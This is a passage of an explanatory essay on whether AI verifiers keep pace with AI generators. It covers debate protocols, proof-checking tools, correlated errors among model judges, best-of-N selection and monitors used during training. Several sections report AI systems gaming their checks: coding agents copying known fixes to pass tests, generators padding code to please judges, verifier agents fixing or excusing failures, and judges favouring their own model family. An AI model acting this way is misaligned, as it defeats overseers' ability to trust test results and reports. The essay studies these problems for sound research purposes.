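A judge sees a long argument in which every checked step seems right, and an opponent who insists there is an error somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were honest and the opponent merely stubborn. If one of a thousand steps is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it only 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to fool anyone, but they thought they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had studied.

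This weakens Christiano's reply to Wentworth. A correct claim that a particular step is flawed may be easy to confirm, but in these debates nobody can identify the flawed step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may also make random choices. Debate then no longer reaches PSPACE and is limited to answers for which the debaters could write out a checkable proof.

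In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the critic estimates how likely claims are to be true instead of having to find the flaw in an argument. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the claim she picked until a person can judge what remains. If one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't point to a serious mistake in his estimates, so she gains almost nothing.

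The drawback is that some honest arguments lose too. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't affect the conclusion much. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, but a July 2026 version repairs the main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or pick one part of it to examine. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support a method. The table shows how much the size of that majority matters.

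| Papers Alice says support the method | False ones needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one random check of those papers finds a false one | Chance with ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | About 95% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | About 20% |

If each of the 99 papers rested on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. When every level has a margin like the one in the first row, the number of debates needed scales with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. With margins as thin as the second row's, it scales with 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000. The new protocol's guarantee also holds for every question, rather than only on average like the earlier one's.

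Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people for verdicts but using no knowledge of how they reach them. Fragile arguments therefore take a lot of work to check under any such protocol.

Many important claims are fragile in this sense. A contract is safe only if every clause is, and a program is secure only if no part lets an attacker in. In the comments below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praises the technical work but says it doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. The method excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving adds that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, because a much stronger model could make arguments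 that a weaker one can't answer.

Chen, Kalai and Xi find a similar limit without a second debater. Their method lets one untrusted prover convince a verifier who checks only a sample of the human judgements, provided the result would still hold if a small share of them were wrong. They cite a proof that no such method can cover every computation, and if a result depends on all of its judgements, someone has to check them all.

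The judge can be wrong too. Lechner and colleagues study debate as a way of training AI systems, and construct cases in which a few wrong verdicts cause many mistakes. In one family of cases, a learner with a perfect judge makes d mistakes, where d can be any fixed number above 1. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d times k. These cases are deliberately difficult, so they show only what can happen, but they are a reason not to assume that occasional careless judgements will average out.

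### What follows for forecasts

No one has proved that checking is generally easier than doing, or that it is generally harder. Anyone who bases a forecast on either claim has to specify what kind of work the forecast covers.

Checking can remain a bottleneck even where it is easier than doing the work. P versus NP compares how long the same computer would take to find an answer and to check one, but in the verification bottleneck, a machine often does the work and a person checks it. Once the machine is fast enough, checking takes most of the remaining time, even if the person finds it far easier than doing the work. The relative ease of checking is therefore a better argument for using AI verifiers than for thinking human ones are enough.

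The work on stability suggests that generators can also make their output easier to check. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. As machine labour gets cheaper, a firm can afford to buy three independent analyses instead of one. Somebody still has to check that the analyses are independent, because three copies of one model might not be.

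Li and colleagues' result means that better debate rules alone won't make checking easy when an argument stays fragile and depends on human judgement throughout. Checking could still become easier if researchers learned enough about human judgement to stop treating it as a black box, for instance by training a model to predict people's verdicts accurately. People would then have to check the model's accuracy instead.

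We can't determine from theory how much real work is fragile, how often faulty work looks sound, or how many flaws an AI critic would miss. Leike proposes measuring part of this by planting a subtle flaw in a real answer and giving people either the original or the altered version. Some of them have an AI assistant, and researchers compare how many people find the flaw with and without one.

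## Are AI verifiers keeping up with AI generators?

Leike proposes planting a flaw and counting who finds it. This measures how well a verifier works at one moment, but generators and their mistakes keep changing. If better generators make mistakes that are harder to notice, verifiers have to improve just to catch the same share of them.

### When only the generator improves

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters check one another's answers. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and covered maths, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every question 64 times. Each verifier then judged eight of the 64 answers, half right and half wrong where possible, without seeing the answer key.

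Better generators' mistakes were much harder to catch. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't just due to the stronger model failing on different problems. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

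A lower catch rate doesn't mean users get worse answers, because stronger generators make fewer mistakes. The table applies the two catch rates to 1,000 answers from each generator, assuming the weaker generator gets half right, the stronger one gets 90% right, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before checking | 500 | 100 |
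| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 83 |
| Correct answers accepted | 475 | 855 |
| Wrong share before checking | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong share after checking | 25% | 9% |

The stronger generator's accepted answers are far more reliable, but the verifier contributes almost nothing to that.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4o filtered the answers to 181 fairly easy maths problems. Filtering helped weak and average generators most. It cut the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and the 27-billion-parameter version from 10.3 points to 2.5. With the strongest generators, GPT-4o was little better than a 7-billion-parameter verifier, because neither caught many mistakes.

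### What a more capable verifier adds

Harder problems mainly led verifiers to reject more correct answers. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, which works badly when it can't solve the problem. On hard problems, 39% of false rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

The benefit of a more capable verifier also depended on problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues scored each verifier by averaging the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Scores rose steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at about 65% on hard maths problems.

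These models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and current models can solve many problems that were hard for all 15, so the 65% plateau is weak evidence of what verifiers can do now. The general pattern may hold up better, because the researchers also found mistakes harder to catch when they tested reasoning models and a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on a different task, comparing how well they state facts with how well they recognise them. In controlled experiments, the researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and after further training on unrelated material, they were better at confirming it than stating it.

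After the researchers changed a fact and retrained the models on it, the models generated the new answer but often marked both the new and old answers as correct. A verifier with this weakness could pass a paper that relies on a result that has since been corrected.

Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both state and recognise facts that people had written about a lot, only recognise those with less coverage, and do neither for those with very little. Newer models are therefore still better at checking facts than stating them, but this advantage depends on earlier writing about the fact, which a new discovery doesn't have. Recognising a fact is also much simpler than checking a long argument, so this study doesn't update the results of Zhou and colleagues.

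### Separating the search for errors from the verdict

Christiano argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a verifier called OSVerify on a similar idea. It checks a mathematical proof in four steps:

1. A model splits the proof in two at a natural break, and may split each half again. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, its halves and its quarters.
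2. A "proposer" examines each piece with the full proof in view. It lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the proof.
3. A "validator" considers one proposed error at a time and classes it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any proposed error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

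Suppose the proposer lists three errors, and the validator judges them substantial 1, 4 and 13 times out of 16. The proof's score is the highest of these fractions, 13/16 or 81%, so a threshold of 60% leads to rejection. Using the highest makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof. The proposer can raise many doubtful objections because the validator filters them.

In research, valid solutions may be rare, and throwing one away can be a serious loss. Nie and colleagues therefore limited how many valid proofs a verifier could reject, then measured how many invalid ones it caught. They compared OSVerify with voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the share of "reject" votes decides. They also trained a version of the validator on proposed errors labelled as substantial or not.

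The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs rejected when the limit on false rejections was 5%. All three methods used the open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam100 (university competition) | Hard2Verify (difficult competition problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

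When each method could use about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per proof on Putnam100, voting caught 41% of invalid proofs, OSVerify 86% and the trained version 95%, so the improvement doesn't come only from using more computing power. Adding more votes soon stopped improving the voting method's results.

The researchers deliberately chose weak models to imitate research that is beyond a model's reliable ability, since the strongest models might have solved the problems. The percentages therefore measure how much the method helps, not how well today's best verifiers perform.

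The 5% limit is also imprecise. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the research benchmark has 35 valid and 59 invalid proofs. Rejecting one valid proof is within the limit, but rejecting two is not. One rejection in 35 is statistically compatible with a true rejection rate as high as 15%. The researchers also chose the thresholds for these results using the proofs they were testing, so the same thresholds may do worse on new proofs.

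### How many proofs experts still have to read

Experts have to read whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose AI writes 10,000 proofs of new results and 1% are valid. A verifier with a false negative rate of 5% accepts 95 of the 100 valid proofs. If it rejects 58% of the 9,900 invalid ones, it accepts the other 4,158. Experts then read 4,253 proofs to find 95 valid ones, or about 45 proofs for each valid one.

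With p as the base rate, the general formula is:

reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the valid proof, and the fraction is the number of invalid proofs accepted for each valid one. The table uses the three rejection rates from the research benchmark, with a false negative rate of 5%.

| Base rate | No verifier | Voting (TNR 35.9%) | OSVerify (TNR 58.0%) | Trained OSVerify (TNR 62.3%) |
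|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 68 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 675 | 443 | 397 |

When 1% of proofs are valid, replacing voting with trained OSVerify cuts the reviews per valid result from 68 to 40. That gain would disappear if the share of valid proofs fell to about 0.59%. At 1%, the verifier would have to reject about 99% of invalid proofs for half of the proofs it accepts to be valid.

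Researchers seeking new discoveries choose which problems to give to AI. Once a generator often succeeds on one kind of problem, they can move on to harder ones, where most attempts fail. The base rate of correct attempts may therefore stay low even as generators improve.

Harder problems may also lead to more false rejections, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' study. If the false negative rate in the example rose from 5% to 30%, experts would need about 60 reviews per valid result instead of 45. They would also never see 30 of the 100 valid proofs.

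On a fixed set of problems, a better generator produces valid proofs more often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Suppose 10% of a generator's proofs are valid and the verifier rejects 68% of the invalid ones. Experts then have to review about four proofs for each valid one. If a better generator reduces the rejection rate to 17%, as in the Qwen example, about 22% of its proofs have to be valid to keep the number of reviews at four.

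The formula treats all reviews as equally long. But the invalid proofs that get past a good verifier may have the subtlest flaws and take experts longest to review. If so, better filtering would reduce total review time by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of reviews.

### Errors in AI-written mathematics

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on stronger models to review 11 preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central mathematical problem. In each one, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after corrections.

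AI can therefore find real errors in research by one of the most capable generators. But we can't tell from the exercise how many mistakes OSVerify missed, and OSVerify's value to a busy referee also depends on how many false alarms it raises. Eleven of the papers with real mistakes still had correct main results, so a mistake isn't always a reason to reject a paper.

Liu, a co-author of the OSVerify paper, describes another case, a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors. OSVerify then found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. The case suggests that a well-designed verifier can sometimes make up for a weaker model, but it doesn't show how often, because OSVerify's developers chose which cases to report.

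Generators also contain verifiers, which become less reliable as proofs get longer, even if their accuracy at each step stays the same. Danus, which Liu helped develop, builds proofs from small facts and uses a verifier to check each one. For one combinatorics problem, its verifier accepted 3,157 facts, and the main theorem needed 499 of them. If one in 1,000 accepted facts were wrong, and errors were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of those 499 was wrong. Liu names occasional false passes as one of Danus's limitations and a reason for developing OSVerify.

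### Where the 21% figure comes from

*The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper on managing trust in AI-generated science, says that current AI finds only 21% of errors in manuscripts. Its abstract gives no source, but the number matches a result in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025). That paper tested ten models on SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, released the month before, found 21.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 10.1%, and none of the open models reached 2%.

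Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Within four attempts, o3 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated or manipulated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors.

Only 6.1% of o3's reports matched an error on the list, so a reader would have to check about 16 reports to find one listed error. The researchers counted every other report as a false alarm. They thought it very unlikely that many of these reports had found real errors missing from the list, but later work gives some reason to doubt that.

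*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, then used GPT-5 again to remove false alarms. The system reported at least one mistake in 99% of the papers. The researchers checked 316 reported mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%), though most of the mistakes were minor. If papers in other fields have as many small errors, some of o3's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

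### Newer tests on manuscripts

Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 errors in papers they had co-written, and their checker found 60% of them.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in a single pass. Google's tool, which uses the same model but divides a paper into sections and gives the difficult ones more computing time, found 26.

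The 21% error detection rate on SPOT and the 90% rate on Google's test a year later aren't directly comparable. Google's test left out the images that o3 couldn't handle, and its grading program accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while SPOT also required the right location. o3 found about 35% of the 48 SPOT errors that didn't depend on figures, which is a somewhat fairer baseline. Progress since then still looks substantial.

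Google also let authors use the tool before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. Of 733 authors who answered the survey for ICML, a machine learning conference, 35% said the tool had found a substantive gap in their theory. But only 65% said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. Authors can quickly dismiss a mistaken comment on their own work, whereas an outside referee may need hours.

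In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors included both false statements and omissions, such as deleting the sentence that explained how a key quantity was calculated. The table shows results for two pairs of successive models. The last column gives the number of comments per planted error found.

| Model | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per planted error found |
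|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |

GPT-5.5 found more errors than its predecessor but made almost twice as many comments. Opus 4.8 found fewer errors than Opus 4.6 and made fewer comments. Part of the difference in errors found may therefore come from how many comments each model makes. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right, so these results don't show which models became better judges.

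Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, which suggests that verifiers can partly make up for one another's misses. The seven that none found were all omissions. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Litvak reports that their best set-up found 71.6% of them, close to his own best result.

Planted errors may differ from real ones. Tests that use them also measure how well AI checks papers with known faults, but the bottleneck depends on how well it checks new work by the latest generators.

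### What a fair comparison would measure

Verifiers have improved. Newer models find many more errors in manuscripts than models from early 2025 did, and better methods improve verification even with the same model. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that generators' mistakes have also become harder to find. None of these studies shows which change has been faster, because none tests each generation of verifiers on the mistakes of generators released at the same time.

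The following made-up grid shows why that matters. Each number is the percentage of a generator's invalid proofs that a verifier rejects.

| | 2024 generator | 2025 generator | 2026 generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 verifier | 70 | 45 | 20 |
| 2025 verifier | 80 | 62 | 40 |
| 2026 verifier | 88 | 75 | 55 |

Verifiers seem to improve quickly when new models are tested on an old collection of errors, as SPOT allows, which corresponds to reading down one column of the table. They seem to be failing when the same verifier is tested against newer generators, which corresponds to reading across one row. Comparing each verifier with the generator from its own year gives 70%, 62% and 55%, so in this example verifiers improve every year but still fall further behind generators.

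A real test of whether AI verifiers are keeping up with generators would need every verifier to have the same false negative rate, because a verifier can catch more mistakes by rejecting more work. The test should use mistakes that generators made by themselves, on problems that are hard for each year's models. The ground truth should not depend on the verifiers being tested.

It would also need to record the base rate, which is the share of generated proofs that are valid. Suppose generators in the grid write 1,000 proofs a year, and the base rate rises from 10% in 2024 to 30% in 2026. If the verifier rejects 5% of valid proofs in both years, expert reviews per valid result fall from 3.8 to 2.1, even though the verifier catches a smaller share of mistakes. But experts have to read nearly two-thirds more proofs, because the verifier accepts 600 instead of 365.

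## When AI checks AI: shared errors and gaming

The catch rates measured so far are for a single verifier checking work that nobody has tailored to it. In practice, a firm may use several verifiers in the hope that each catches what the others miss, but they may all miss the same errors. It may also have its generator write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, which favours drafts whose scores are too high. Both practices can therefore make an accurate verifier less useful than its catch rate suggests.

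### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in a batch of contracts. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, the share that both miss is:

p² + φp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors each checker misses, and φ is the correlation between their misses. φ is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers always miss the same errors. With p at 0.1 and φ at 0.5, both checkers miss 5.5% of the errors. The second checker then catches only 45% of the errors the first missed, compared with 90% for an independent checker.

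Adding more checkers may catch almost no further errors. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if no checker of this kind can catch about 5.3% of errors, and each checker independently misses 5% of the rest. The table shows how many of 1,000 errors would get past all the checkers.

| Number of checkers | Misses independent | 53 errors invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 1 | 53 |
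| 10 | 0 | 53 |

Extra checkers can also do harm by rejecting more sound contracts. If one objection is enough to reject a contract, and each checker independently objects to 5% of the sound ones, ten checkers together reject about 40% of them.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers worried about shared errors long before AI verifiers existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

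Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

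About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers first examined all appeared at both universities. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation matters for AI because the errors left in work that has passed several checks may mostly be ones that such checks miss.

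Their data show that a second program was still worth having. On average, one program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and two programs failed together on about 13. Treating every disagreement as an alarm would have caught about 98% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on fewer than one test in a million, so the assumption of independence was badly wrong even though the correlation (φ) was only about 0.02. When checkers are very reliable, a tiny correlation can account for nearly all of their joint misses.

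The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of the method criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

### How often language models err together

Language models learn from similar data, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

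Choosing models from different developers helped a little. Allowing for other differences, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers, so the problem may grow as models improve. Faulty answer keys might explain part of this, because two models that give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of a similar pattern in a much smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models. Those models were confident in their shared wrong answers, so a firm couldn't find such errors by looking for low confidence.

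These studies tested models as solvers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested them as judges, asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For k = 9, the judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, a measured rate that corresponds to the floor in the table above. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

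Kohli tested older models, such as GPT-4o. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But newer studies of other tasks also found that models share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges of AI replies provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. On one set of replies, judges from different model families shared noticeably fewer errors, but the ten still provided only as much evidence as 3.4 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

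The highest error correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also expected, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

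These measurements support the correlation penalty in Catalini and colleagues' economic model, but none of them measures its size. Estimating it would require testing how often a verifier misses the errors of the particular generator it checks.

### Judges that favour similar models

Kim and colleagues came close to such a test by using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models stronger than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

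This resembles self-preference, in which a model acting as a judge favours its own output. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge can also favour the output of other models from the same family.

A firm could therefore discard the better draft if it asked a model with this bias to choose between the model's own draft and an employee's. Hiding the names might not help, because a model can still favour a familiar style or overlook the kinds of mistakes it usually makes.

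### Choosing the best of many drafts

Because AI drafts are cheap, a firm can generate a hundred and keep the one the verifier scores highest, a method called best-of-N selection. Some drafts score highly because they are good and others because the verifier has overrated them, so this method selects for verifier error as well as quality.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what this costs in a simple model where scores and true quality both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The expected true quality of the chosen draft is:

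ρ × E[max_N]

E[max_N] is the highest score the firm can expect among N drafts, and ρ is the correlation between score and true quality. Scores and true quality are both measured in standard deviations above the average draft. The formula holds because, in this model, true quality is ρ times the score plus an error unrelated to the score. Choosing the draft with the highest score therefore leaves the expected error at zero.

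| Drafts | Expected top score | True quality if ρ = 0.9 | True quality if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |

When ρ is 0.5, the chosen draft is only half as far above average as its score suggests, and the gap between score and quality widens with more drafts. A firm with this verifier would need about 570 drafts to match a perfect verifier with ten. But in this model more drafts always help a little, so an imperfect verifier wastes computing power without making the work worse.

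### When more choice makes the work worse

Real verifiers can do worse than that. Reddy M and Karmakar cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which continued optimisation against a fixed reward model kept raising the scores it gave, but true quality peaked and then fell.

The simple model doesn't include this effect because, in it, the verifier's error is equally likely to help any draft. Suppose instead that one draft in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the verifier and gets the top score despite being worthless. With ten drafts, the chance that the firm picks such a draft is about 1%. With 1,000 drafts it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

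Reddy M and Karmakar produced a similar decline with tiny arithmetic programs, whose true quality they could measure by running them. Their verifier judged the programs by surface features. On a scale from 0 to 1, true quality started at 0.08, peaked when the verifier chose among about 512 programs, and fell back to 0.10 with 2,048. Choosing programs by running them instead raised true quality to 0.83.

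With a richer set of programs, a weak verifier's results levelled off instead of declining, and a stronger verifier's results were still improving at 4,096 candidates. In another test, two Claude models judged AI-written Python code without running it. When the weaker judge chose between two programs, its choices were 84% as good as the best available. With 32 programs, this fell to 73%. The stronger judge fell only from 86% to 82%, which could have been chance. More capable verifiers may therefore stay reliable when choosing among more candidates, though these programming problems were fairly easy.

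Ordinary sampling was more dangerous than deliberate attempts to fool the judge. On 13% of the problems where quality varied, the 32 honest attempts included a program that failed most of its tests but that the weaker judge rated highly. When the researchers asked a model to write subtly wrong code, most of its code was correct and the judge wasn't fooled.

A verifier's errors matter more when its scores are used to train the generator than when they are used only to pick among drafts. Each round of training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores well by gaming the verifier.

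### The Verification Horizon

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the Chinese AI developer Alibaba, argues that a verifier needs to be practical to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and hard to game, and that existing verifiers usually manage two of the three. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what users want. AI judges are also practical at scale and cover more, but generators learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to game, but too slow to use at scale.

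In one experiment, researchers gave agents real bugs from public software projects and rewarded them when their repairs passed the project's tests. In 4% of the attempts the researchers analysed, agents looked up the original repair online and copied it instead of working out their own. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The team then added a monitor that read each agent's commands and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. During training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three sets of repair tasks.

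| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, nothing suspicious | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, flagged by the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor. But the counts in the middle row come from the same monitor used in training, so they leave out any tricks it missed. Some of the flagged repairs might also have succeeded without the shortcut.

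When an AI judge scored web pages by reading only their code and screenshots, generators learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this problem and led to better pages.

For whole software projects, the team used an AI agent as the verifier. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the generator's mistakes before grading or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best attempt on 67% of tasks, up from 58%, but an even longer list of rules lowered this to 60%.

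The paper concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as generators become more capable. This generalises from the team's experience, since none of the paper's experiments keeps one strong verifier unchanged through several generations of generators. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide every question about what programs do. Christiano's answer to the halting example also applies here, because a customer can reject any program that isn't clearly correct.

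The conclusion is also too broad for some verifiers. A program that checks arithmetic doesn't become less accurate when generators improve. But the rule it applies can differ from what people want, and stronger generators are better at finding the places where the two differ. Keeping some tests secret is one way to measure this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents see tests of each feature separately, then uses hidden tests that combine the features as a real user would. An agent that does well on the visible tests and badly on the hidden ones has probably learned to pass tests without building what the user asked for.

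Released models may have picked up such habits. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant. This is one person's impression.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use different checkers. This used to be expensive for software, because N versions cost about N times as much as one, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has led people to try it again. Ten verifiers still need ten times as much computing as one, and the measurements above suggest that a majority vote among them helps little.

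A firm can get more from the same verifiers by asking for specific objections instead of votes. In the Colombian law test, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting couldn't identify which one. When the task is finding errors, one verifier's objection is enough if someone can confirm it. OSVerify works this way, and the same principle explains why Litvak's systems together found far more planted errors than any of them did alone. However, someone has to spend time checking every objection, including the false alarms, and errors that no model detects will remain.

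Running the code, where possible, gives evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. But tests take computing time, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls running them an important efficiency bottleneck in training coding agents. If one model writes both the program and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Formal proof covers every case instead of a sample, but somebody has to state exactly what the program should do. According to *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, proof-based checking works on tasks designed for it, mostly single functions that come with a specification. It was still unclear how far this extends to ordinary production code.

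The most direct remedy is to retrain the verifier on fresh ground truth. Reddy M and Karmakar had a verifier repeatedly choose programs, then ran its choices and retrained it on the results. After 12 rounds, the choices of the weaker verifier they tested had an average quality of 0.31, compared with 0.18 without retraining. When they trained a generator against a fixed verifier, the true quality of the generator's output fell by 90%. Retraining the verifier on real results for a tenth of the output kept true quality six times as high as with the fixed verifier, and worked better than retraining it on an AI judge's opinions.

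The choice of items to label matters. In the experiment with richer programs, 300 labels on programs the verifier chose helped more than 3,000 on random programs, because its choices included the ones it overrated. The advantage disappeared on real code with a very weak verifier, whose choices were hardly better than random. How the verifier learns from its mistakes also matters. Showing an AI judge a list of its past errors made its scores less accurate, while a small model trained to correct those scores reduced the error by 59%.

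### Running expense or lasting limit?

If verifiers need updating whenever generators improve, verification requires ongoing work. Whether that work limits output depends on how much new ground truth each update needs.

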